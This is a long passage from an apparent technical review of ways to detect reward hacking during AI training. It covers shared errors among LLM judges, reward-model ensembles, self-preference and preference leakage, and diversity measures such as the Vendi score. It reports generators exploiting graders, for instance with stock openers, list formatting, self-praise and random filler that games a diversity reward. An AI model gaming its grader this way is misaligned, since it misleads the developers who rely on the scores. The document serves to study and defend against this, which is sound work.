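Unanimous verdicts were also much less reliable than they looked. All nine judges agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of them, while independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02%. The three-family panel that Mahmoud and colleagues used may have the same problem, since three models can all accept a false credit for the same reason.

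Some of the shared errors may not be errors, because people disagree about many of these sentence pairs. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people chose the same label, the panel was still worth only 2.7 independent votes. People also share errors, though apparently fewer. Kohli estimated that ten human labels per item were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset.

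### Three ways to measure shared error

Raw agreement is a poor measure of shared errors, because two accurate models agree most of the time just by being right. In an invented example, two models each answer 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly.

| Outcome | Questions |
|---|---|
| Both right | 72 |
| Only model A right | 8 |
| Only model B right | 8 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 9 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 3 |

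Kohli's measure is the correlation between the models' errors. If the errors were independent, both models would be wrong on 4% of the questions (0.2 × 0.2), but they are both wrong on 12%. The correlation is (0.12 − 0.04)/(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.5.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models give the same answer on questions they both get wrong. Here the answers match on 9 of 12 such questions, or 75%. Random guessing among the three wrong options would give 33%.

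Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), which compares observed agreement with the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

The models in the example agree on 81 questions, so observed agreement is 0.81. Two independent models would both be right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 and would both pick the same wrong option with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3, so chance agreement is 0.653. CAPA is therefore (0.81 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653) = 0.45. A CAPA of zero means the models agree as often as independent ones would, and a negative value means they agree less often.

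CAPA can also use the probabilities that a model assigns to each option. Observed agreement is then the chance that an answer drawn from one model's distribution matches an answer drawn from the other's, averaged over the questions. This distinguishes a model that gives the wrong answer slightly more probability than any other option from one that gives it nearly all the probability.

One of the three measures can change while another stays the same. If the models gave the same wrong answer on only 4 of the 12 questions they both got wrong, as expected from random guessing, CAPA would fall to 0.31 but the correlation would stay at 0.5. If both models were wrong on only 4 questions, no more than expected by chance, and gave the same wrong answer on 3 of them, the measure used by Kim and colleagues would still be 75%.

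The r in the derivation is a correlation between errors in scoring, which none of these numbers measures. CAPA and the matching rate usually come from models answering exam questions. They are still informative, because a model is likely to mark a wrong answer as right if it would have given that answer itself.

### More accurate models make more similar mistakes

Kim and colleagues applied their measure to two public leaderboards. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, 349 models had answered 12,032 questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing.

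In a regression, pairs of models from the same company matched more often, by 6.6 percentage points on the Hugging Face data and 2.2 on Helm. Sharing a base architecture added another 7.6 points on the Hugging Face data, where architectures are public.

More accurate models also matched more often, even after accounting for company and architecture. Adding up the coefficients, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average match 13.5 points more often on Helm and 5.0 points more often on the Hugging Face data. The effect of accuracy is much larger than that of a shared developer on Helm, but somewhat smaller on the Hugging Face data. Each effect has the same direction in both datasets, but the largest effect is different.

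Models from different companies can also share errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated relationship between the two models. A developer who had picked one to check the other would have thought they were independent.

Goel and colleagues found the same trend with CAPA. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in the same group from other developers. On two benchmarks of difficult questions, similarity rose with accuracy. They checked whether question difficulty explained the trend, but similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, the kind developers use as judges.

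Replacing a mediocre reference grader with an excellent one reduces the number of errors, but the remaining errors are more likely to be ones the training grader also makes.

### Changing the seed

The easiest way to get a second grader is to retrain the same model with a different random seed. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) carefully tested how much this helps, in an early study of the question. Its models are tiny by current standards, but few later experiments have isolated the effect as cleanly.

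They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 that differed only in the random seed, which also determined the sample of text each copy saw. They then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same human preferences, with five more seeds. This gave 25 reward models for each task and model size, all with similar accuracy on ordinary test data.

To test this on summaries of Reddit posts, they used one reward model to pick the best of 64 summaries of each post, then scored the chosen summaries with the other reward models. The table shows how much higher the chosen summaries scored than an unselected one.

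| Size of reward model | According to the model that chose | Same pretraining, new fine-tuning seed | New pretraining seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million parameters | 1.39 | 1.32 | 1.11 |
| 770 million | 2.12 | 1.96 | 1.56 |
| 3 billion | 2.21 | 1.96 | 1.68 |

For the largest models, the visible gap is 0.25 with the same pretraining and 0.53 with a new pretraining seed. Both gaps come from the same inflation B, so 1 − r for graders with the same pretraining is 0.25/0.53, or 47%, of its value for graders with different pretraining. If a new pretraining seed made the biases completely unrelated, r would be 0.53 for graders that share their pretraining, and any remaining correlation would make it higher. The same calculation gives lower bounds of 0.71 and 0.73 for the two smaller sizes. If the derivation's assumptions roughly hold, a grader with only a new fine-tuning seed hides more than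 half of the inflation.

Averaging the scores of five reward models (an *ensemble*) helped when the developer used the average as the training grader. A larger reward model scored the selected summary higher than an unselected one 85.3% of the time with a single 3-billion-parameter grader, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared the same pretraining, and 90.0% with an ensemble whose members were pretrained separately.

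But reinforcement learning still produced exploits that every member rewarded. On a helpfulness task, about 8% of the replies in the human preference data were lists, compared with roughly half of the model's replies after training against the ensemble. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the post. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensemble members disagree usefully about outputs similar to their training data, but extrapolate in the same wrong direction for outputs far from it.

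Many later designs make ensembles cheaper by sharing more between the members. *UMM-RM*, a 2025 paper on reward models, lists several, including a single network with multiple scoring layers on top. But sharing the network removes the difference in pretraining that helped most in the Reddit experiment.

### Changing the training data

Graders trained on different data should share fewer errors than graders that differ only in their random seed. Eisenstein and colleagues found some evidence of this when they compared two reference graders. One was a larger T5 model fine-tuned on the same preferences as the training graders, and the other was PaLM 2, a general language model that had not been trained on those preferences. Scoring with PaLM 2 revealed more cases where further training made the outputs worse. The two models also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect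 of the data.

Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues ran an earlier and more direct test in chemistry, in *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers* (2019). They used classifiers that estimate whether a molecule acts on a given protein. They split each dataset in half and trained three classifiers: the training grader on one half, a control on the same half with a new seed, and another control on the other half. As three generators optimised molecules against the training grader, its score climbed while both control scores lagged and sometimes fell. They concluded that the generators were exploiting quirks of one classifier and its data, and recommended stopping when the control scores stop rising.

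Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022) repeated the experiment in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules* and disputed that conclusion. They kept 10% of the molecules out of training, scored them with all three classifiers, and found that the classifiers disagreed before any optimisation. For one protein, even the held-out molecules with the highest training scores, between 0.5 and 0.6, scored below 0.2 on the control with new data. Across the datasets, the gap between the training score and that control's score grew with the training score, to about 0.3, while the gap to the control with only a new seed did not grow.

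Langevin and colleagues then estimated what control scores to expect if the generators only selected for high training scores. They recorded the spread of control scores among held-out molecules at each level of training score, and used it to calculate the range that should contain 95% of control scores at each step of optimisation. The observed control scores never dropped below that range, so this selection may explain them without any new kind of exploit.

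Langevin and colleagues are right that a gap doesn't prove that the generator has learned an exploit. In the best-of-16 example too, selection opens a gap without any learning. But the score is still inflated, and a chemist who trusts it will overestimate the molecules. Their range is best used as a baseline: a reference score below it suggests that training has gone beyond ordinary selection. Estimating the range requires held-out outputs with training scores as high as the optimised ones, which are scarce. The original datasets contained only 667 to 842 molecules each, and Langevin and colleagues had to add artificial variants to get smooth estimates.

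Their other experiment is less reassuring than they suggest. They built two tasks on which the classifiers agreed from the start, and found no major gap during optimisation. For one task, they produced this agreement by splitting pairs of similar molecules between the two halves of the data. That makes the two training sets nearly alike, which probably raises r, and a high r would close the gap even if the inflation remained. On both tasks, one generator produced absurd molecules, with repeated rings and long chains of sulphur atoms, while the control scores rose along with the training grader's.

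### Changing the architecture or the developer

Some rubric graders are now *decision models* rather than language-model judges. A decision model reads a response and a list of criteria, and returns a probability for each permitted verdict without writing any reasoning. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares two decision models, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three language models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. All five graded the same 5,003 response-criterion pairs, which also had human verdicts.

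The three language models judged the same responses as Jev for 84 of its most confident errors on graded scales, 12 from each of seven datasets. Of their 252 verdicts, 96.0% repeated Jev's wrong answer. If the errors were independent, the expected figure would be 50.3%, based on how often each judge gave that answer to other responses with the same criterion and human score. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. The baseline matters because judges that are all a little strict would often agree anyway.

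The result for Jev hardly changed with more expensive models from the same three vendors, which repeated 94.8% of Jev's confident errors. Rao and Callison-Burch can't say why the errors coincide, because neither TypeSafe nor the three vendors disclose their training data. But the Decider's released training code uses a model related to GPT-5.6 Luna to label some examples, which may explain some of the Decider's shared errors.

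The 96% figure probably overstates how often these judges would miss gaming. Human raters disagreed with each other on most of the responses in question, so some of the "errors" may be defensible. Jev and the language models also tended to score below the human raters, whereas a generator benefits from scores that are too high. The Decider was an exception on one dataset of student essays, where its confident errors were not repeated more often than the baseline. It matched the human score on 47% of the essay criteria, compared with only 14–30% for the three language models. A grader can therefore avoid the shared errors, although nobody has explained how the Decider did.

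Using judges from different developers does little by itself to reduce shared errors. In Kohli's panel, errors correlated at about 0.44 between models from the same developer and 0.39 between models from different ones. The three most similar pairs each combined models from different developers, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each developer reduced the panel from 2.2 effective votes to 1.9, because the best judges tended to fail on the same items.

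### Changing the kind of evidence

All of these graders judge an output by reading it and drawing on what they learned in training. A check with access to other evidence can fail for different reasons. For example, the result of a laboratory assay doesn't depend on a classifier's training data, and a wrong answer won't match an answer key however convincing it sounds.

*JuryProbe* (2026) applies this idea to panels that check facts from memory. It tests whether the judges overlook the same corrupted facts, and sends the panel's riskier approvals to a verifier that consults outside evidence, which requires fewer lookups than checking everything. The verifier may still be a language model that misreads its source, but it doesn't have to remember the fact correctly, which removes one major cause of shared error.

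Such evidence is easiest to find for factual claims and much harder to find for questions such as whether an essay is well organised or advice is tactful. For those questions, human readers' judgments may be the only substantially different evidence.

### When the reference grader resembles the generator

A reference grader can be unrelated to the training grader and still be too closely related to the generator. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 compare summaries of news articles. Each model tended to prefer its own summaries, which is called *self-preference*. This can be detected without human ratings. If neither model favored itself and GPT-4 gave its own summaries a 60% chance of being better than GPT-3.5's, GPT-3.5 would give its own 40%. The two figures added up to more than 100% for each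 pair of models.

The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own writing, and found that self-preference rose with this ability. On one of the two news datasets, swapping the labels naming each summary's author reversed the preferences of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. This suggests that recognition causes some of the preference, but the swap had no clear effect on the other dataset or on Llama 2.

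Using a different model as the judge doesn't remove the problem. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark 39 models' answers to 8,707 questions without giving the judges an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after accounting for the models' real accuracy (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct, but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, even though the Llama model was 10 points more accurate than Qwen2.5-7B on multiple-choice versions of the questions.

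When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for grading others, that model marked wrong answers correct if they matched its own. It therefore overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

The resemblance can also come from training data. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small "student" models on a larger model's answers, then used the larger model as a judge. The judge favoured its own students, an effect they call *preference leakage*. They also expect it when the judge is descended from the model that wrote the data or belongs to the same family. Developers often train on other models' outputs, so a generator and a grader with different names can be related in this way.

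To measure this leakage, they trained two students, each on data from a different model, and had both models judge both students. Suppose a student wins 60% of its comparisons when judged by its teacher and 40% when judged by the other model. The average is 50%, and the teacher's 60% is 20% higher than that. The leakage score is the mean of this percentage difference over the two students.

| Pair of teachers and judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
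|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The scores near zero in the last row could mean that neither judge favours its own student, or that GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 have similar biases and each favours both students. Like the gap between two graders, the score does not detect biases that both judges share.

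A reference grader's favouritism towards the generator affects a check on a training run differently from errors it shares with the training grader. If the reference grader overrates the generator's style by the same amount at every checkpoint, its scores are too high but their trend is unaffected. If training moves the generator away from that style, the reference score could fall without any loss of quality, causing a false alarm. If the reference grader makes the same factual errors as the generator, it will mark them as correct at every checkpoint.

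Asking the judge to reason at length may reduce one kind of dependence and increase the other. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that long reasoning before the verdict made models less likely to prefer their own answers when those answers were worse. In Kohli's panel, however, reasoning raised the correlation between judges' errors from 0.39 to 0.46.

### Is a better grader worth more than an unrelated one?

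One might object that independence is a distraction, because a grader that makes very few errors can't share many with the training grader. On this view, a developer should use the best grader available, even if it is a larger model from the same family as the training grader.

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* found that models which are better at a task are better judges of it, and that much of capable models' preference for their own answers is legitimate because those answers are better. Kohli's best single judge did about as well as the full panel on one dataset and clearly beat it on two others (84.2% against 77.7% on one of them), although identifying the best judge requires labels. The strong grader that Mahmoud and colleagues used made far fewer mistakes than the weak one from the same company.

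We can use the derivation to work out when the objection holds. If the reference grader's bias has standard deviation s₂ and the training grader's has s₁, the reference score is inflated by r(s₂/s₁)B. This inflation is smaller when the reference grader is better, which lowers s₂, or unrelated to the training grader, which lowers r. Suppose s₁ is 2, as in the worst best-of-16 case, where quality rises by 0.79. We can then compare two possible reference graders.

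| Reference grader | Standard deviation of bias | Correlation with training grader | Rise in reference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better but related | 1 | 0.8 | 2.05 |
| Weaker but unrelated | 3 | 0.1 | 1.26 |

The weaker grader gives the more accurate average, even though its typical error on a single output is three times as large. Its errors are mostly unrelated to what the developer selected for, so they average out, and over 300 prompts they would move the average by only about 0.17. Adding more prompts would not remove the better grader's extra 1.26 points.

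A weaker, unrelated grader is often the better choice for deciding whether a training run has gone wrong, because that judgment depends on averages over many outputs. The stronger grader is preferable for judging a single response, where errors can't average out. It can also be more accurate on averages if its bias is small enough. With a bias of 0.3 instead of 1, it would show a rise of 1.17, which is closer to the truth than the weaker grader's result.

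The weaker grader must also respond properly to quality. Otherwise a gap will open even in a healthy run, as in the earlier example of a grader that always gives half the training grader's score. A grader that barely beats guessing is useless as a reference, no matter how independent it is.

The cause of the training grader's mistakes also matters. If it misreads long responses because it is too small, a larger sibling will probably catch most of the exploits. If it rewards a confident tone because of the data its developer used to train the whole family, the sibling may reward it too.

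A developer can test for shared errors with a few hundred human labels. The developer takes the outputs that the training grader wrongly accepts and counts how many each candidate reference grader also accepts. A candidate that accepts 60 out of 100 can expose at most 40 of those errors, however well it scores on a benchmark. The labelled outputs should come from late in a training run, since graders that disagree on ordinary answers may still agree on the ones that training has produced.

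## Checking the diversity of outputs

Another kind of check measures how similar the outputs are to one another, without using graders' verdicts. An exploit that raises the grade of one response will usually raise the grades of others too, so training makes the exploit more common and the outputs become more alike. The generator that began 94% of its outputs with "Thought Process:" is an extreme case.

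Good habits also make a generator's outputs more uniform, as when it learns to state the dose of every drug. So a loss of diversity shows that the generator has adopted a habit, but a developer still has to find out what the habit is.

### Within one prompt and across prompts

Outputs can become alike in two ways. The generator may give nearly the same answer every time it is given a particular prompt, or it may answer different prompts in the same way.

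The difference is easiest to see with entropy, which measures how unpredictable a choice is. An even choice among two options has an entropy of 1 bit, among four options 2 bits, and among sixteen options 4 bits. If X is the prompt and Z is the output, then

H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z|X)

H(Z) is the total diversity of the outputs. H(Z|X) is the diversity among answers to one prompt, and I(X;Z), the *mutual information*, measures how much the output depends on the prompt. Here is an invented example with four equally common prompts:

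| What the generator does | Total | Within a prompt | Dependence on the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses among four approaches specific to each prompt | 4 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Chooses among the same four templates for every prompt | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Uses one approach specific to each prompt | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Uses one template for everything | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

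A generic exploit, such as a confident opener that the judge scores highly, makes answers to different prompts more alike, though answers to any single prompt can still vary widely, as in the second row. An exploit tied to one question, such as a particular wrong answer that the judge marks correct, makes repeated answers to that question converge, but they remain different from the answers to other questions.

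*RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui et al., 2026) found the pattern in the second row among agents trained with reinforcement learning. The agents' written reasoning still varied between attempts but no longer depended much on the task, which the paper calls *template collapse*. To detect it, the researchers calculate the probability that the generator would produce a given piece of reasoning under each of 64 prompts. If the reasoning responds to its own prompt, that prompt should usually give the highest probability. Under complete collapse, it does so only 1 time in 64.

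A measure of this kind had a rank correlation of +0.39 with the agents' final performance, while entropy measures had correlations of −0.11 to −0.14. These agents were not gaming a learned grader, and the test would be weaker on ordinary answers, because an answer that names the drug in the question is easy to match to its prompt even if it ends with the same flattery as every other answer.

### Counting shared words

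The measures that need the least computation count *n-grams*, which are runs of n consecutive words. One common measure divides the number of distinct n-grams in a set of outputs by the total number. If two outputs both read "The drug is safe", they contain six two-word runs, of which three are distinct, so the ratio is 0.5. If the second output reads "This medicine causes no harm" instead, all seven runs are distinct and the ratio is 1, although the two outputs mean the same thing.

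This ratio also tends to fall as outputs get longer, because longer texts reuse common phrases. Training against a learned grader often lengthens outputs, so an uncorrected ratio can fall for that reason alone. Some versions therefore compare the number of distinct n-grams with the number expected for a text of that length.

Another option is to compare outputs in pairs. In *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use BLEU, a standard score for n-gram overlap between texts. For each response, they compute 1 minus its BLEU score against every other response to the same prompt, then average the results.

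Word counts work well for detecting exploits that use literal repetition, including repetition within a single output. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trained a model to write critiques and rewarded it when they resembled human ones. Late in training, the model repeated the same critiques within a response. Its reward for the critiques rose while its reward for reaching the right verdict fell.

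### Comparing embeddings

Developers detect outputs that have the same meaning but different wording by comparing their *embeddings*, the vectors that a model assigns to them. Outputs with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions, so the cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how similar the outputs are. The simplest summary is the average similarity over all pairs of outputs.

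The average dissimilarity between outputs is insensitive to a loss of diversity when there are many kinds of output. Suppose the outputs fall into m equally common groups, identical within a group and completely different between groups. Two outputs drawn at random then have an average dissimilarity of 1 − 1/m. A drop from four groups to two lowers this average from 0.75 to 0.5, but a drop from twenty groups to ten lowers it only from 0.95 to 0.90.

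Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, proposed a measure that halves in both cases. It borrows from ecology, where researchers express the diversity of a habitat as an effective number of species. For n outputs, the calculation starts with an n × n matrix K of their pairwise similarities, with 1s on the diagonal. Dividing K by n gives a matrix whose eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ are never negative and add up to 1, so they can be treated like the shares of n species. The *Vendi score* is the exponential of their entropy:

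Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

The table works this out for four outputs.

| Four outputs | Eigenvalues of K/4 | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| All completely different | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 4 |
| Two pairs, with a similarity of 0.8 within each pair | 0.45, 0.45, 0.05, 0.05 | 2.77 |
| Two identical pairs | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 2 |
| All identical | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |

A developer can look for sameness within a prompt by calculating the score over several answers to it, and across prompts by calculating the score over one answer to each of many prompts.

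Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) compared 21 embedding-based measures of diversity in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*. They built sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences, varying the number of topics, how evenly the sentences were spread over them, or how different the topics were. They checked whether each measure ranked the sets correctly by diversity. Average pairwise distance did worse than several alternatives. The Vendi score had an average rank correlation of 0.77 with the correct order. The best measure, which builds a graph over the embeddings and computes the graph's entropy, had 0.88.

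Evenness is probably the most relevant of these properties, because an exploit makes one kind of output more common well before it removes the others. The graph measure was also the best choice for evenness. But a developer monitoring a training run may have only 16 answers per prompt, and the benchmark does not show how the measures rank on such small sets.

In some settings, the choice of diversity measure hardly matters. Koddenbrock, Rapp and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Diversity Collapse and Validating Mask-Conditioned Diffusion for Labeled Microtubule Microscopy*, trained an image generator to produce microscope pictures of protein filaments. Late in training, individual pictures still looked realistic, but their textures had become nearly uniform. Over 161 checkpoints, the Vendi score and the average pairwise similarity had a correlation of 0.98 in absolute value, and using either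 one led to the same choice of checkpoint in all eight runs. The pictures all came from one narrow domain, and their pairwise similarities probably rose and fell together, which would make the two measures equivalent. A developer who sees both measures move in such a setting should count that as one piece of evidence.

### Predictability and the spread of scores

A language model can also measure diversity without an embedding. In *I've Seen How This Goes*, Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026) give a *base model* (a language model trained only to predict text) several responses. If the responses follow a pattern, the base model should easily predict the last one from the others.

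They measure its *surprise* at a response, which is −log₂ of the probability it assigns to the text, divided by the length in bytes. Averaged over many random orderings, the surprise at the last of n responses is aₙ. Random characters would get a high aₙ, since nothing makes them predictable, so Khoriaty and colleagues multiply by a coherence term:

diversity = C × aₙ, where C = 2^(−average surprise at each response on its own)

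With some invented numbers, the score works like this:

| Responses | Surprise alone | Surprise after the others | C | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent and varied | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Fluent, one template | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Random characters | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0.016 | 0.09 |

On the benchmark where it did best, this score separated high-diversity from low-diversity sets of human-written responses with 84.6% accuracy, compared with 89.7% for a sentence embedding. The score can pick up patterns that an embedding ignores, such as a shared layout. But its coherence term does not reliably filter out partial nonsense. With one base model, scrambled text built from several templates scored 0.29, higher than the 0.19 for coherent text with several distinct themes. Scores from different base models are not comparable, so a developer has to use the same base model throughout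 a run.

The spread of the training grader's scores among answers to one prompt is the signal that takes the least extra computation, because GRPO already calculates it. Khoriaty and colleagues report that Wang and colleagues used this spread in 2025 as an early warning of collapse in agents, since near-identical answers tend to get near-identical scores.

An exploit can increase the spread of scores before reducing it. Suppose an exploit adds 2 points to a response's score and appears in a share p of responses, independently of everything else that affects the score. It then adds 4p(1 − p) to the variance of the scores, which is 0.19 when 5% of responses contain the exploit, 1 when half do, and 0.19 again at 95%. The spread therefore rises until half the responses contain the exploit, then falls. A real improvement worth 2 points would produce the same curve, so the spread can help detect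 when something changed but not whether the change was good.

### Varied wording, narrowing content

Surface measures such as n-gram diversity can miss a collapse in the diversity of outputs. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled 16 answers per prompt from the open model Olmo 3 at different stages of training. The average Vendi score fell from about 3.4 in the base model to about 1.8 in the finished models, while n-gram diversity held steady or rose. For one finished model writing stories, n-gram diversity rose from 0.23 to 0.80 and the average embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20, which means the stories became more similar in content even as their wording varied more.

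He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Diff*, found a similar split in agents that edit code. In their experiments, a language model proposes edits to a machine-learning program, and an edit stays if it improves a chosen metric when the program runs. To measure surface diversity, the researchers compared the text of the last 20 accepted edits. To measure diversity of intent, they embedded a one-sentence description of each edit's purpose and counted the clusters.

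Over 500 rounds, surface diversity barely changed, while the number of clusters fell by 50–70%. On one task, the researchers also sorted the edits into nine kinds of change. The entropy of the distribution across these kinds fell from 1.76 to 1.18 between rounds 30 and 300, equivalent to a drop from 5.8 to 3.3 effective kinds. By round 300, the agent's score on the metric it was optimising had improved 2.0 to 2.6 times as much as its score on held-out tests.

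Even a sound improvement might have produced some of that shortfall, because the held-out tests covered related but different material. Most of the metrics were also benchmark scores rather than scores from a learned grader.

The more informative result comes from changing the agent's diversity directly. He and colleagues favoured rarer kinds of edit and rejected proposals that were too similar to recent ones. The share of the improvement that carried over to held-out tests rose from 44% to 71%, with almost no loss on the optimised metric. This suggests that narrowing causes some of the overfitting. (The recovery in the number of clusters is weaker evidence, because the filter rejected edits using embeddings of the same descriptions that the researchers clustered.)

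A run can also produce a narrow range of outputs without overfitting much. When the researchers instead undid edits whenever the held-out tests lagged too far behind, 67% of the improvement carried over, but most of the loss of clusters remained.

### Templates in trained models

Reading outputs in batches can reveal similarities that no one thought to measure. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) trained language models against reward models that sometimes preferred deceptive answers. They then had GPT-4o read batches of the trained models' responses and look for odd text and repeated structures.

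Nearly all responses from the smallest Qwen model opened with "Unfortunately", followed by "I must inform you" or "I must disclose". Llama models showed milder patterns, such as opening with "Certainly" or ending by offering more information. Many of the Qwen responses were truthful, and Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model had learned a stylistic shortcut that earned high rewards regardless of content.

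There is a more innocent explanation for part of this. Honest answers in the training data often revealed something unwelcome that the system had been told was sensitive, and "Unfortunately, I must inform you" is a natural way to begin such an answer. To find out whether the opener is an exploit, a developer would have to test whether it raises the reward of an answer that discloses nothing.

### Losing diversity without gaming

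Diversity falls in most post-training, including training without a grader. In 2023, Kirk and colleagues found that reinforcement learning from human feedback made summaries less diverse both within and across prompts. Researchers have since found that much of the loss occurs earlier in training. Karouzos and colleagues followed one version of Olmo 3 that first learned to imitate reasoning written by two other models. After this imitation stage, it was 62% less diverse than the base model, measured by average embedding distance. A version trained on broader data was 38% less diverse after the same stage. Khoriaty and colleagues found a similar pattern in the older OLMo 2, where their diversity score fell from 0.48 to 0.33 during imitation and then to 0.28 over the two remaining stages.

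Reinforcement learning can reduce diversity even when the reward is perfect. If two answers are equally good, a generator that always gives the first gets the same average reward as one that alternates, so the objective doesn't penalise dropping the second. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward itself causes this collapse. But the collapse need not be quick. Six Olmo models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model kept, on average, 93% of the base model's diversity.

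Some of the lost diversity consists of mistakes. A model that gives many different wrong answers to a sum becomes less diverse when it learns the right one. Karouzos and colleagues separated this effect from real narrowing by comparing only correct answers. With this restriction, 38% of the fall in diversity remained on one set of programming problems and 83% remained on a test of following instructions.

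Nor does a large fall mean that outputs got worse. The finished Olmo models' stories fell from 6.9 effective kinds to about 2.6, but a language-model judge preferred them to the base model's stories more than 97% of the time. (That judge could of course be overrating a formula.)

A model that games its grader can also lose diversity. *GARDO* (2025) describes image generators, trained without a KL penalty, that earned high scores from the training grader but did poorly on diversity and on graders not used in training. But diversity also falls in many honest runs. Suppose, for illustration, that it halves in 90% of gamed runs and 80% of honest ones. Seeing it halve would then multiply the odds of gaming by only 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1. Evidence from ordinary training suggests that the real ratio is not large either.

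### An exploit inside varied text

An exploit may also be too small to change a diversity measure much. Researchers have planted a bias toward self-praise in judges to test detectors. Suppose a model exploits this bias by adding the same sentence of self-praise to four completely different answers, which raises the similarity of every pair from 0 to 0.1. One eigenvalue becomes 0.325 and the other three become 0.225, so the Vendi score falls from 4 to 3.94. With 16 answers, it falls from 16 to about 15.2. Average pairwise distance falls proportionally more, from 1 to 0.9, but few developers would investigate a run over either change.

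Comparing parts of outputs is a more sensitive approach. A developer can count the most common opening words across several hundred prompts, or measure the share of responses that contain the same sentence. Surprise under a base model could also reveal repeated parts. If the model has nine responses in its context that end with the same sentence, its surprise should drop sharply at that sentence in the tenth, even if the average over the whole response barely changes. The sentence count would miss self-praise that the generator phrases differently each time, and the surprise measure would probably miss most of it too.

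### When diversity is rewarded

A generator can also game a diversity measure added to the reward. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) describes a model trained on grade-school mathematics with one reward for correct final answers and another for diversity. The model learned to answer the question and then add random text. The researchers tried weighting the diversity reward by how similar the response's embedding was to the prompt's, but the model switched to filler that was superficially related to the question. The problem did not appear when a reward model scored the entire response, because filler then lowered the score.

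Hu and colleagues ran into a related problem when they rewarded diversity in all responses or only in wrong ones. Responses became extremely long, and accuracy on test problems fell. A length penalty stopped the growth but did not restore accuracy. Rewarding diversity only among correct responses worked, but that requires a trustworthy way to tell which responses are correct, which a developer worried about the training grader doesn't have.

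Bad outputs can also look diverse without any such reward. Unrelated strings of nonsense have low similarity to one another and so get a high Vendi score. Friedman and Dieng therefore recommend using the score alongside a measure of quality. If the training grader supplies that measure, the check depends on the grader it is meant to test, so the quality score should come from a reference grader or from people.

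### Choosing an embedding and a baseline

An embedding can reveal an exploit only if the exploit changes the vectors. Su and colleagues found that measures built on an embedding of writing style could not detect differences in the range of topics. Conversely, an embedding trained to match sentences by meaning may largely ignore a confident tone or a bulleted layout, the kinds of features graders overrate. A developer can test for this before training by adding a suspected exploit to half of a set of ordinary answers and checking whether their vectors move closer together.

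The embedding should also not come from the training grader. Many reward models calculate their score as a weighted sum of the numbers in their last layer, which is a convenient layer to use as the embedding. But training for a higher score pushes outputs in the direction that those weights define, so the outputs will tend to look more alike after any run that raises the score, whether or not they improved. And if the grader fails to distinguish vague answers from complete ones, the layer may place them close together, so a shift from complete answers to vague ones would hardly change the embeddings. This argument is based on how such graders work, not on an experiment, but the problem is easy to avoid because many other embedding models are freely available.

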